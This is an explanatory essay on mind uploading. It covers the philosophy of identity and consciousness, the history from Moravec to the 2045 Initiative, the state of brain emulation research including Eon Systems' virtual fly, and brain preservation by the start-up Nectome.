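# Mind uploading: human immortality or replacement by human-like AI

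## What mind uploading is and why its meaning is disputed

Mind uploading is the proposal to move or copy a person's mind from a brain to a computer. In the usual plan, scientists record the structure of a person's brain in great detail, build a computer model that works as that brain did, and run it. The running program is called the upload. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and the technology remains almost entirely theoretical. People are interested in it largely because a program does not age, can be backed up, and can move to a new machine when the old one fails. If the upload is the same person as the original, uploading would let that person outlive their body.

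Critics of this plan say that the person dies and a machine with that person's memories takes over their name and friendships. On this view, uploading on a large enough scale would replace humans with human-like machines. Supporters and critics can agree about every physical step and still disagree about whether the person survived. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, traces the disagreement to two old problems: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Calling the resulting program an "upload" settles neither problem.

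### The procedures

Chalmers says that many people expect destructive uploading to be the first feasible form. Technicians freeze the brain and slice it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant components lie and how they connect. A full map of the neurons and their connections is called a connectome. It does not show how neurons behave over time, so the technicians must load it into a model that also reproduces that behavior. The scan need not happen immediately after death. Some people already pay for cryonics, the storage of a brain or body at very low temperature, in the hope that someone will revive or scan them later, though Chalmers notes that nobody knows whether cold storage preserves enough information for that.

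Non-destructive uploading would leave the original alive. It requires a scanner that, like functional MRI, tracks brain activity from outside the skull, but in enough detail to record what happens at single synapses, the junctions between neurons. Chalmers saw no prospect of such a scanner in the near future.

Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece while the person goes on thinking. In the version Chalmers describes, a microscopic device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour, takes its place and moves on to the next. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published the most famous version, which is older and more dramatic, in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and retold it at article length in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989).

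The patient lies awake with a numbed skull and a computer alongside. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places its hand, which is fitted with microscopic instruments, on the brain's surface. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, using magnetic resonance to make a three-dimensional chemical map and antennas to pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general understanding of how human brains work to write a program that models this layer. The program runs on the computer and receives the same inputs as the living tissue. The patient and surgeon compare its output with the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two nearly match.

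Then the patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes replace the layer's signals to the rest of the brain with the program's. The patient presses and releases the button repeatedly and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue that no longer does anything, and moves the hand a fraction of a millimetre deeper to start on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark the patient sees through the eyes of a new body.

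The button is a weaker test of the patient's survival than it looks. The patient seems to survive because there is no gap in consciousness and each step has the patient's approval. But the physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, pointed out that a person might well fail to notice losing a small part of the cortex. As more of the brain goes, less of the person remains to notice anything, so awareness could fade without the patient ever complaining. When a patient reports no change, this shows only that the reports stayed the same, and a good enough program would be expected to give the same reports without being conscious.

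Moravec himself did not think the slow pace essential. His undated essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes a variant of the surgery that proceeds in clumps of about 100 neurons, then offers an alternative for people squeamish about surgery. The whole brain is scanned once, a new body is built while the person waits, and the old body is discarded. He holds that a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original.

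Reconstructive uploading rebuilds a mind from medical scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and the testimony of acquaintances, with little or no use of the brain itself. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might reconstruct much of a mind from these records, because the general structure of human minds limits what the missing parts could be. Moravec's essay describes a computer that its owner wears through the prime of life, perhaps as a pair of glasses. It starts with the features common to all human minds and the wearer's genetic makeup, learns to anticipate the wearer's every response by watching and listening, and soon can pass for the wearer on the phone with friends. When the wearer dies, it continues in a mechanical body. In *Mind Children*, Moravec also suggested that future computers might resurrect the long dead by calculating the past backwards from the present. Penrose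 called this a total misconception, since no increase in computing power would make the calculation possible and nobody could measure the present accurately enough to begin it.

### Emulation, identity and survival

The difference between Moravec's glasses and his surgeon is usually described as the difference between simulation and emulation. A simulation, in the loose sense, reproduces how something behaves. A whole brain emulation reproduces the parts of a brain and their causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, so that the correct behaviour results from the correct inner workings. Writers don't always keep to this distinction, and Moravec calls the surgeon's programs simulations. The choice of level is important because a model that treats each neuron as a simple unit leaves out chemistry that may matter.

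Some related terms describe models that fall short of a whole person. A partial brain emulation reproduces some working parts of a brain, or consists of the knowledge needed to build such a model. Human-like AI thinks or behaves much as people do but is not a copy of any particular person. Brain-like AI, or neuromorphic AI, uses working principles from the brain and need not resemble a person.

Suppose the emulation is perfect. For every neuron there is a piece of program that gives the same output for the same input, and the pieces connect as the neurons did. Chalmers calls this a functional isomorph. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on what its parts do and how they interact, not on what they are made of, so a functionalist should expect the isomorph to be conscious. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living tissue can produce it. The two sides disagree about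 what sort of thing consciousness is. Chalmers notes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like the computer in that simulating it produces the real thing.

Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. Two things are qualitatively identical when they have all the same qualities, and numerically identical when they are the same thing. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences and the same apparent memories, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. An upload could likewise match its original in every testable respect without being numerically identical to the original. This is easiest to see in non-destructive uploading, where the original survives the scan and can meet the copy.

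Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to continue. On the psychological view of identity, a person survives if their memories, character and mental life continue in the right way. On the biological view, a person is a living organism and survives only as long as that organism does. Moravec holds a bold version of the psychological view, which he calls pattern identity. He argues that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and the rest "is mere jelly." His critic Mark Gubrud replies that "pattern" is a stand-in for "soul." In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view and 17% a biological one, while most of the rest were unsure or held another view.

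### From "transmigration" to the 2045 Initiative

Moravec called the operation "transmigration", an old term for the passage of souls. To support the idea, he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina, then multiplied by 10,000 to get ten trillion for the whole brain. Based on how fast computing was getting cheaper, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years. Supercomputers passed it long ago and no upload followed, so speed was evidently not the only thing missing.

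Other writers took up the idea in the 1990s. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen if people learned to upload brains before building human-level AI by other means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined uploading as the transfer of a mind from a biological brain to a computer, in a list of frequently asked questions about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularize the wider idea of humans merging with machines. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that this merger would have happened by 2099. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the "singularity", a period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, would come in 2045.

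Mind uploading has also been called "downloading". In 2010 the physicist Mark Gubrud recalled that people in the 1980s and 1990s used that word and were thinking of backup copies: after an accident, doctors could put the file into a freshly cloned body. In his account, "uploading" turned this insurance policy into a dream of ascension. Goertzel explained in *Liberating Minds from Brains* (2002) that uploading a file usually means sending it to a more powerful machine, which fits Gubrud's account. The chronology is less tidy than Gubrud suggests, though. Hanson was already writing "upload" in 1994, and Moravec's 1989 text already described the ascension, with the transferred mind thinking a thousand times faster and travelling between planets by laser. "Download" also remained in use. In 2013 a reporter used it in Vice's *Dmitry Itskov's Immortal Robots Hit the Big Stage in Name Only* to describe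 the best-known attempt to turn the idea into a programme of work.

That attempt is the 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in February 2011. It has four stages, each named after an "avatar", or substitute body. Avatar A, with a target date of 2020, is a robot that a person controls through a brain-computer interface. Avatar B, planned for 2025, is an artificial body that houses a living human brain. Avatar C, planned for around 2035, has an artificial brain that receives the personality of someone at the end of life. Avatar D, planned for 2045, is a body made of light. The Initiative missed the first two dates. It also had difficulty with money early on. In an interview for Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013), Itskov said he had naively expected everyone to be interested once they heard that the project was possible, and had since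 decided that he needed a business case.

Itskov and his colleagues offered the project both as a treatment and as a plan for the species. Avatar C is for a dying person whose body is past repair. In *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York*, the Initiative's science director, Randal Koene, described the long-term survival of species and civilisation as paramount. The Vice reporter summed up the same congress's message as a warning that humanity was more or less doomed unless people put their brains into robot bodies by 2045.

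### Immortality and successors in the same books

Moravec had combined the two from the start. In the preface to *Mind Children*, about a hundred pages before he describes the robot surgeon, he predicts that cultural change will sweep humans aside and their "artificial progeny" will usurp their place. He invites readers to take pride in these descendants.

In *Gnosis in Cyberspace?*, the scholar of religion Oliver Krueger (2005) calls Moravec, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Frank Tipler "posthumanists". On his reading, all four expect humankind to give way to artificial intelligence and link this to a promise of unending life inside computers. Tipler, whose vision is the largest in scale, holds that once the sun has burned out, humans can survive only as programs in gigantic machines.

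In *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, Krüger (2021), writing under the German spelling of his name, calls human immortality "a welcome side effect" of the machines' own progress. In his earlier article, he argued that no human being could have written such a philosophy without including the gift of immortality. The two remarks are consistent if the philosophy is mainly about the progress of machines and immortality makes it bearable to human readers. Moravec's account of his own motives fits this reading. He found it disappointing to think that "our artificial progeny" would upstage him, and he wanted to participate fully in what they did.

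Krüger interprets books by four men whom he grouped together because they share these ideas, so the pattern he finds describes some founding texts and not everyone who would like to be uploaded. He stresses this limit himself. By his account, transhumanists mostly seek longer lives and better minds for human beings, through diets, drugs, prostheses and cryonics, and the human being remains central. He also concedes that the boundary between these four men and transhumanists is fuzzy. Minsky, for example, spoke at transhumanist congresses and advised a cryonics foundation.

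Many transhumanists' views do not involve uploading. Stolyarov (2013), in *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same*, argues that approving of uploading is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a transhumanist. He would rather repair the ageing body and add artificial parts as needed, and he expects medicine to manage that before anyone can reverse-engineer a brain. Gubrud, who is outside the movement, calls uploading one of its central dogmas, but two readers who commented on his essay remembered the transhumanism of the 1970s and 1980s as not including it. Stolyarov also says that no serious transhumanist thinker he knows of endorses scanning a mind into a computer and then killing the body. Moravec recommended more or less that, so the claim holds only if one follows Krüger and counts Moravec outside the movement.

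### What "replacement" can mean

People who say that uploading would replace us may mean any of three things. First, a copy may replace a person. If the biological view is correct, this happens to each patient in destructive uploading, and it would be a death even if nobody else ever used the machine. Second, digital beings may replace the species, as biological humans dwindle and uploads or other AIs carry on. Successionists hold that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to succeed humanity. Third, machines may take control while humans live on without much say in what happens. Penrose worried about a grim form of this. He wrote that if computers can imitate everything a brain does and yet feel nothing, conscious beings on this planet will have handed themselves over to "insentient robots."

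A project can go well by one of these measures and badly by another. In the world Hanson sketched in 1994, uploads come first, copying them is quick and cheap, they multiply, wages fall, and uploads dominate. Suppose that the psychological view is correct and that each person scanned really did wake up inside the computer. Uploading has then worked for those people, and no impostor has replaced them. People who refused the scan are still alive too, but they now compete for work with minds that cost almost nothing to duplicate and that hold most of the power. Biological humans have therefore lost control. Whether humans in general have lost control depends on whether uploads count as human, which is contested.

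So "immortality or replacement?" has no single answer. It breaks up into questions that one can answer separately, and a favourable answer to one does not guarantee a favourable answer to the next:

- Does the model reproduce one particular person, or is it a human-like AI with that person's biography?
- Is the upload conscious?
- If it is, has the original person survived, or has someone new come into existence with the same memories?
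- If most people became uploads, would humanity have continued in another form, or ended?
- What would happen to the people who stayed biological?
- Would the research produce brain-like AI before it produced a single upload, so that people who feared being overtaken by machines had helped to build them?

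## When a brain model is a particular person and when it is only a human-like AI

Human brains are alike in most respects. They contain the same broad types of neuron in the same regions, and damage to a given region tends to cause similar problems in different people. A computer model that captured only these shared features might see, speak and reason much as people do, and it would be a human-like AI. To be a copy of a particular person, a model must also capture whatever makes that person's brain differ from everyone else's, and then keep working as that brain would have.

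### What the model has to capture

Nobody could look up Anna's wiring in a standard atlas of the human brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each of which may connect to thousands of others, and genes don't determine every connection. Even genetically identical *C. elegans* worms, which have only about 300 neurons and a famously regular nervous system, differ in some of their synapses, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Anna's connections also reflect decades of experience.

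The state of each synapse matters too. A signal at one synapse may push the next neuron strongly toward firing, while a signal at a neighbouring synapse has little effect or makes the neuron less likely to fire. Learning changes these strengths. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all existing maps at this resolution, show a synapse's shape but very little about the chemicals it releases or the receptors that receive them. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also influence each other with chemicals that travel outside the synapses. So even for the animal with the best-studied wiring, the map alone isn't enough to work out which neuron affects which.

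There are also rules by which all this changes over hours and days, a process neuroscientists call plasticity. Under one well-known rule, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker when it fires just after. In slower and more drastic changes, neurons grow new connections and prune old ones.

Suppose that a scan captured every one of Anna's connections at its correct strength, but the program then held them fixed. The model could still process sights and sounds. It could even keep a telephone number in mind for a few seconds, since neurons can pass activity around a loop. But once that activity died down, the network would be the same as before. The model might remember Anna's childhood but would never remember this morning, like a patient whose injury has spared old memories but stopped new ones from forming. Zanichelli and colleagues grade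 brain models on how much their connections can change, from completely static networks to networks that grow and prune connections. A companion scale grades how long learning lasts, from seconds to years. To carry on Anna's life, a model has to reach the far end of both scales.

Some of the model doesn't have to come from Anna, though. The rules of plasticity probably vary much less between people than the synapses do, so researchers might work them out by studying other people or animals without making the model much less like her. But if her memories depend on which of her neurons connect and how strongly, they can only come from her own brain.

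### How much of any brain researchers have recorded, mapped and modelled

To build an emulation, researchers record neurons firing in a living animal, map the animal's wiring after it dies, and fit a computer model to both sets of data. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, which followed his work on the report, Schons argues that the main obstacle for small animals has been getting the data to set each neuron's parameters correctly, rather than computing power. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, far more than a worm has, but a single digital neuron with a few synapses already has hundreds of parameters.

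The table shows how far the work had got by late 2025, drawing on Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About half | About ten individual animals | Crawling, simple responses to the surroundings |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Whole-brain images; tracing and checking unfinished | Some eye-movement circuits, responses to a moving scene |
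| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Complete | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million, in the cortex | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Very small samples in hospital patients | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Large test runs with estimated wiring |

The recording figures look better than they are. The usual method makes active neurons glow and films them, often at 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to catch the individual spikes of many neurons. Sessions last minutes or hours, and the animal usually has to keep its head still. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and nobody has yet recorded that share of any animal's neurons at once.

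The worm is the field's standard embarrassment because its connectome dates from 1986 and no one has yet emulated it convincingly. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to record than large ones. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that no current software can track, so recordings from freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. The 1986 map combined data from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, so the first connectome did not describe any single animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to estimate many of its electrical parameters from other species, and its simulated worm is capable of basic locomotion. Another group trained artificial neural networks on pooled recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' future activity. The predictions held for about 20 seconds,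 but the networks were not designed to reproduce the biophysics of any worm.

The zebrafish project has come closest to collecting the data that a copy would need. Researchers at Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval fish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, so they have both activity and wiring from one individual. According to Schons, the matched zebrafish datasets have cost more than $10 million since 2019, and checking the traced neurons has taken the most labour.

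Fly researchers have since extended their maps beyond the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a study published in Nature on 8 June 2026 that traces how the nervous system connects with the rest of the body. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that the fly's whole nervous system has around 160,000 neurons. The new map includes some of what earlier brain-only models had to leave out.

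For the mouse, the largest effort so far comes from the Allen Institute in Seattle. In November 2025, it and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has nearly ten million neurons, about a seventh of the number in a mouse's brain, and 26 billion synapses. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections that combine measurements from many mice, so it represents the mouse cortex in general rather than that of any individual mouse.

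A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without being a copy of a particular person. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the full human count, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Although the simulation was based on a real individual, it wasn't a copy of him, because the connections were guesses at the scale where his memories would lie.

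### What a scan costs

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would run in parallel for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. The tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into fragments or merges two into one, and a person has to search the images for these errors. Schons reports that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, 70 million mouse neurons would take 2.8 billion hours.

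Schons used to think figures like these made brain emulation absurd, but three advances changed his mind. Expansion microscopy soaks tissue in a polymer that swells and enlarges it up to twentyfold, so ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. Protein "barcodes" from the non-profit E11 Bio give each neuron its own colour. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, checks whether a proposed tracing looks like a real neuron and cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. With these, he thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions.

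The first human connectome would cost about a thousand times the mouse figure, or roughly $100 billion at current equipment prices. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of one cent per neuron. The images would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Schons's optimistic guess for a complete human emulation is tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. That is less than his estimate for the wiring map alone at today's prices, so it depends on costs continuing to fall steeply. He says the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years.

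The prices for connectomes cover only the wiring. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would yield 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The best current methods record about a million cells 20 times a second, and only after surgeons open the skull. Schons and his co-authors expect that recording single neurons across a whole mammalian brain will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. So anyone who wants to emulate a particular human will have the structure of that person's brain but hardly any record of how its neurons behaved, and will have to infer the behavior from the structure.

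Researchers plan to learn how to make that inference by studying animals in which they can measure both, and to pool data from many brains. Schons therefore expects the first human emulations to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving." Such a model might take its wiring from one donor and its firing properties from hundreds of others. It could greatly help medicine, and if functionalism is correct it might even have a mind. But it would not preserve any of the donors, because it would be a blend of many people's data rather than a model of one person's brain.

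### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up working toward human brain emulation, released a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walks across sand toward slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, then walks on and eats. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers beside it. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," and millions of people saw the claim.

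Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Eon combined parts that other groups had already published. The central one is a 2024 brain model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections taken from the fly connectome. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, loses charge over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, which moves inside a physics engine.

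The system runs in a 15-millisecond loop. When a virtual leg touches sugar or virtual dust lands on an antenna, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, and activity spreads through the connectome. The program then reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain toward the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "forward", "left" or "groom". These instructions go to controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies. The controllers move the body, and its new position determines what the fly senses next.

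Eon compares these few neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body, and they call the activity of the visual system "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does. The model largely lacks plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. In the terms above, the demonstration has detailed wiring, crude synapses and almost no rules of change.

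Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is the fullest reply. The foundation, which promotes research on whole brain emulation, argues that the body hides the brain's mistakes. NeuroMechFly can already balance and walk, so it will turn even a noisy or badly timed command into a tidy step. The surroundings also help, because they leave only one sensible thing to do at each moment. If so, replacing the brain with a random signal generator might produce much the same film. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests an even simpler substitute, a script that makes the fly groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar and otherwise walk forward. Eon's model lacks the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that translate commands into leg movements in a living fly.

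Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tried a substitution of this kind. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how her team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, using deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to link the two. The fly walked despite having a worm's brain. This doesn't reproduce Eon's set-up exactly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, while Eon's own account describes imitation-trained controllers and hand-chosen links. But Brunton's result shows that a convincing walk is not evidence that the brain model is correct. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation Report, concedes much of this. He told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy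 of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The brain model deserves more credit than the video. In 2024, before the model had a body, Shiu and his colleagues sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. A circuit's wiring alone evidently reveals a lot about what it does. The match covered feeding and grooming, and Schons notes that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

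Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in degrees. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that every model built on anatomical data would then be a partial upload, including the two brain models that Eon borrowed. Accuracy does come in degrees, since one emulation can be closer to its original than another, but calling a model an upload also means claiming that it continues some individual. The wiring in the main brain model comes from one real female fly, but the demonstration doesn't depend on anything she had learned, and any other fly's wiring would presumably have worked as well. Carboncopies Foundation calls a model generic if it doesn't carry the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual.

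### When machine learning fills the gaps

If scans of human brains will have gaps for decades, and AI is good at filling gaps, someone could build a complete working model from an incomplete scan. The worry is that the more of Anna's brain the software has to supply, the less the result is a copy of Anna and the more it is a new human-like AI with some of her features.

The argument is that a scan fixes some of the model's parameters and leaves others open. The model won't run until every parameter has a value, so the engineers fill the gaps with software that has learned from other brains and estimates the most likely values given the scan. Suppose the visible shape of a synapse accounts for 80% of the variation in its strength. The software can recover that 80%, but for the rest it uses whatever is typical of synapses with that shape, so Anna's own deviations from the typical are lost.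 Models of two people made this way are more alike than the people themselves, and if the scans are poor enough, the models are nearly the same person with different biographies.

This argument is right about the danger but wrong if it treats all machine learning alike. When PATHFINDER matches two fragments to the same neuron, it helps read Anna's brain, and a human can check its errors against the images. Estimating a synapse's strength from its shape is riskier but still legitimate if the estimates prove accurate, just as a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. The danger arises when engineers adjust the open parameters until the model behaves acceptably, because very many settings will produce acceptable behaviour and nothing in the training selects for Anna's.

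However, machine learning can sometimes recover what a scan missed. The visual model in Eon's demonstration, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, took its wiring from the connectome and learned the values that the connectome left open by training on a visual task. Its predictions matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments. But every fly's visual system has to detect motion, so training a model to do the same guides it toward the right values. No comparable task would guide a model of Anna's brain toward her memory of her grandmother's kitchen. Lappalainen's model also used a circuit template based on many instances of the same circuit, which suits the repeating structure of a fly's eye but would not work for anything that occurs only once.

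So whether the model is still Anna depends less on what share of the parameters software supplied than on whether those values match hers or the average person's, above all in the parts of the brain that hold what she learned. Nobody knows yet how much individual detail a model can lose before it stops being a copy, partly because neuroscientists don't know which features of the brain store that detail. The loss would also be hard to notice, because a model with gaps in Anna's past would tend to fill them with plausible human memories and couldn't tell these from hers.

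### Imitations built from texts and recordings

Some imitations of a person use no brain data. Moravec's computerised glasses and Chalmers's reconstructive uploading were early versions of the idea. Language models have made a modest form of it easy, since anyone with enough of a person's letters, messages and recordings can train a chatbot to sound like them.

Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference between simulation and emulation with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there isn't one. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain.

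Someone who writes 2,000 characters a day for 60 years leaves about 44 megabytes of text. The raw images of a single human brain would take up roughly fifty trillion times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because most of the image data is redundant or unrelated to memory, but the gap would still be large after correcting for that. Video and sound recordings would add many gigabytes, but only of what the person did and said while being recorded. They would miss thoughts that never affected anything outside the person's head, and people keep a good part of their lives to themselves.

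The diary chatbot has real information about one person but doesn't model a brain, while the Fudan simulation has billions of model neurons but none of the person's memories. A combination would be much more persuasive than either. A company could train a generic human emulation on a client's messages and recordings. The result would think in a human way, know the names of the client's children and sincerely claim to be the client, and friends might well accept it. It would still be a human-like AI with the client's biography, because gap-filling would have supplied everything and a scan of the client's brain nothing.

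This is why the Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to judge emulations by whether their internal activity corresponds to the original's, rather than by performance, which an imitation can also be good at. But the test is hard to carry out for a human, since nobody will have a full recording of the original's neurons to compare with the copy.

### Preserving a brain for a later scan

The start-up Nectome sells a new kind of cryonics, which is meant to keep a client's brain intact until someone can scan or revive it. Its founder, Aurelia Song, also helped found Eon Systems and now advises it. *Less Dead* (Song, 2026) describes the method. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock proteins in place by binding them together. They also add cryoprotectants, chemicals that prevent ice from forming, and store the body at −32°C. The fixed body keeps for months at room temperature,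 which leaves time for an open-casket funeral.

MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* introduced Nectome to the public in 2018. The company's team had recently preserved an elderly woman's brain, starting two and a half hours after her death. MIT then ended a research contract connected with the company. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome, the 100% fatal brain freeze startup* (2018) covered the university's statement, which said neuroscientists could not yet tell whether any preservation method keeps all the kinds of biomolecules that memory and the mind depend on.

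The same year, the technique won a prize for preserving a pig's brain under laboratory conditions. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, the prize required preserving the connectome of a large mammal's whole brain. Song says Nectome spent the next seven years trying to match this result after a realistic death, and found that the procedure has to begin within twelve minutes, far sooner than in the 2018 case. Nectome therefore accepts only terminally ill clients who schedule their deaths under Oregon's law on medical aid in dying. Clients can specify how they would like to come back, and may rule out destructive uploading.

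The animal evidence is still thin. According to one reader's comment on *Less Dead*, Nectome's new study used five pigs, and the procedure failed in the first two because of a misplaced tube but succeeded in the other three. The reader, who said they were not an expert in biochemistry, thought the company had somewhat overclaimed its results. In the same discussion, Song confirmed that Nectome had preserved no clients as of March 2026. It planned an initial price of $250,000 and was selling places in advance at a discount. Harms, who visited the company the following month and bought two places, reports in *Nectome* a price as low as $20,000, which he attributes partly to "severe uncertainties" about the world and the business.

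Song's claim that Nectome preserves all the information that revival would need is stronger than the evidence supports. Good electron microscope images show that someone could trace the wiring, but they don't establish whether the fixed tissue also retains the strengths of the synapses in a readable form. Fixation also makes it impossible to record the neurons in action. Surgeons sometimes cool patients and stop their circulation for half an hour, until the brain shows no electrical activity, and the patients routinely recover. Their memories evidently survive in something more durable than continuous firing. But those brains restart by themselves, whereas someone would have to work out from a preserved brain's structure how it used to run.

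Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025. The physicians had to imagine a patient whom technicians had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose brain scans and biopsies then showed intact structure down to the synapses, including the distribution of key biomolecules. They estimated how likely it was that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind long-term memory and personality, so that revival might be technologically possible, even in the distant future. The median estimate was 25.5%, which is far from certainty and is easy to misread as the chance that the patient would actually be revived.

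The survey assumed near-perfect preservation and asked only whether the information would survive in it. For an actual client to be revived, the preservation would also have to go that well, the storage would have to last, and someone would have to invent a method of revival and use it. Each of these requirements lowers the odds. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues blur this distinction when they refer in one passage to "25.5% revival success" and compare the figure with the 22% of patients who reach hospital alive after resuscitation for cardiac arrest. The 22% comes from counting survivors, while the 25.5% is a guess about something nobody has done. When the survey asked more simply whether preservation might allow some form of revival, 47% of the physicians found the idea implausible and 28% found it plausible.

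Physicians are also not specialists in how brains store memories. In an earlier survey by the same three researchers, neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that current methods, under ideal conditions, preserve a brain well enough for at least one possible method of revival. The researchers have a stake in the subject, since Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of abolishing death. Even so, their figures are a reason to doubt Nectome's confidence. The typical neuroscientist would presumably have given the method better than even odds if current neuroscience implied that it works.

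An animal experiment could provide better evidence than any survey. Researchers would teach a fly or a fish something that others of its kind don't know, then preserve and scan its brain. Engineers would build a model from the scan without being told what the animal had learned. If the model reproduced that knowledge, at least one memory would have survived the whole process, because software trained on other animals could not have supplied it. Eon's fly did not test this, because every fly can walk, groom and feed. Song expects impressive uploads from chemically fixed brains within the next decade.

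## Whether an emulated brain would be conscious

Suppose the program works just as Anna's brain did, down to each synapse. It talks like Anna, remembers her grandmother's kitchen and says it is delighted that the procedure worked. It still may or may not feel anything. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, and a zombie if it behaves like a conscious being but has no experience.

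Anyone who uploads in order to live longer needs the program to be conscious, because otherwise nobody will experience the extra years. Chalmers says that someone who left behind only an unconscious upload would arguably not exist at all, or would have at best "a sort of zombified existence."

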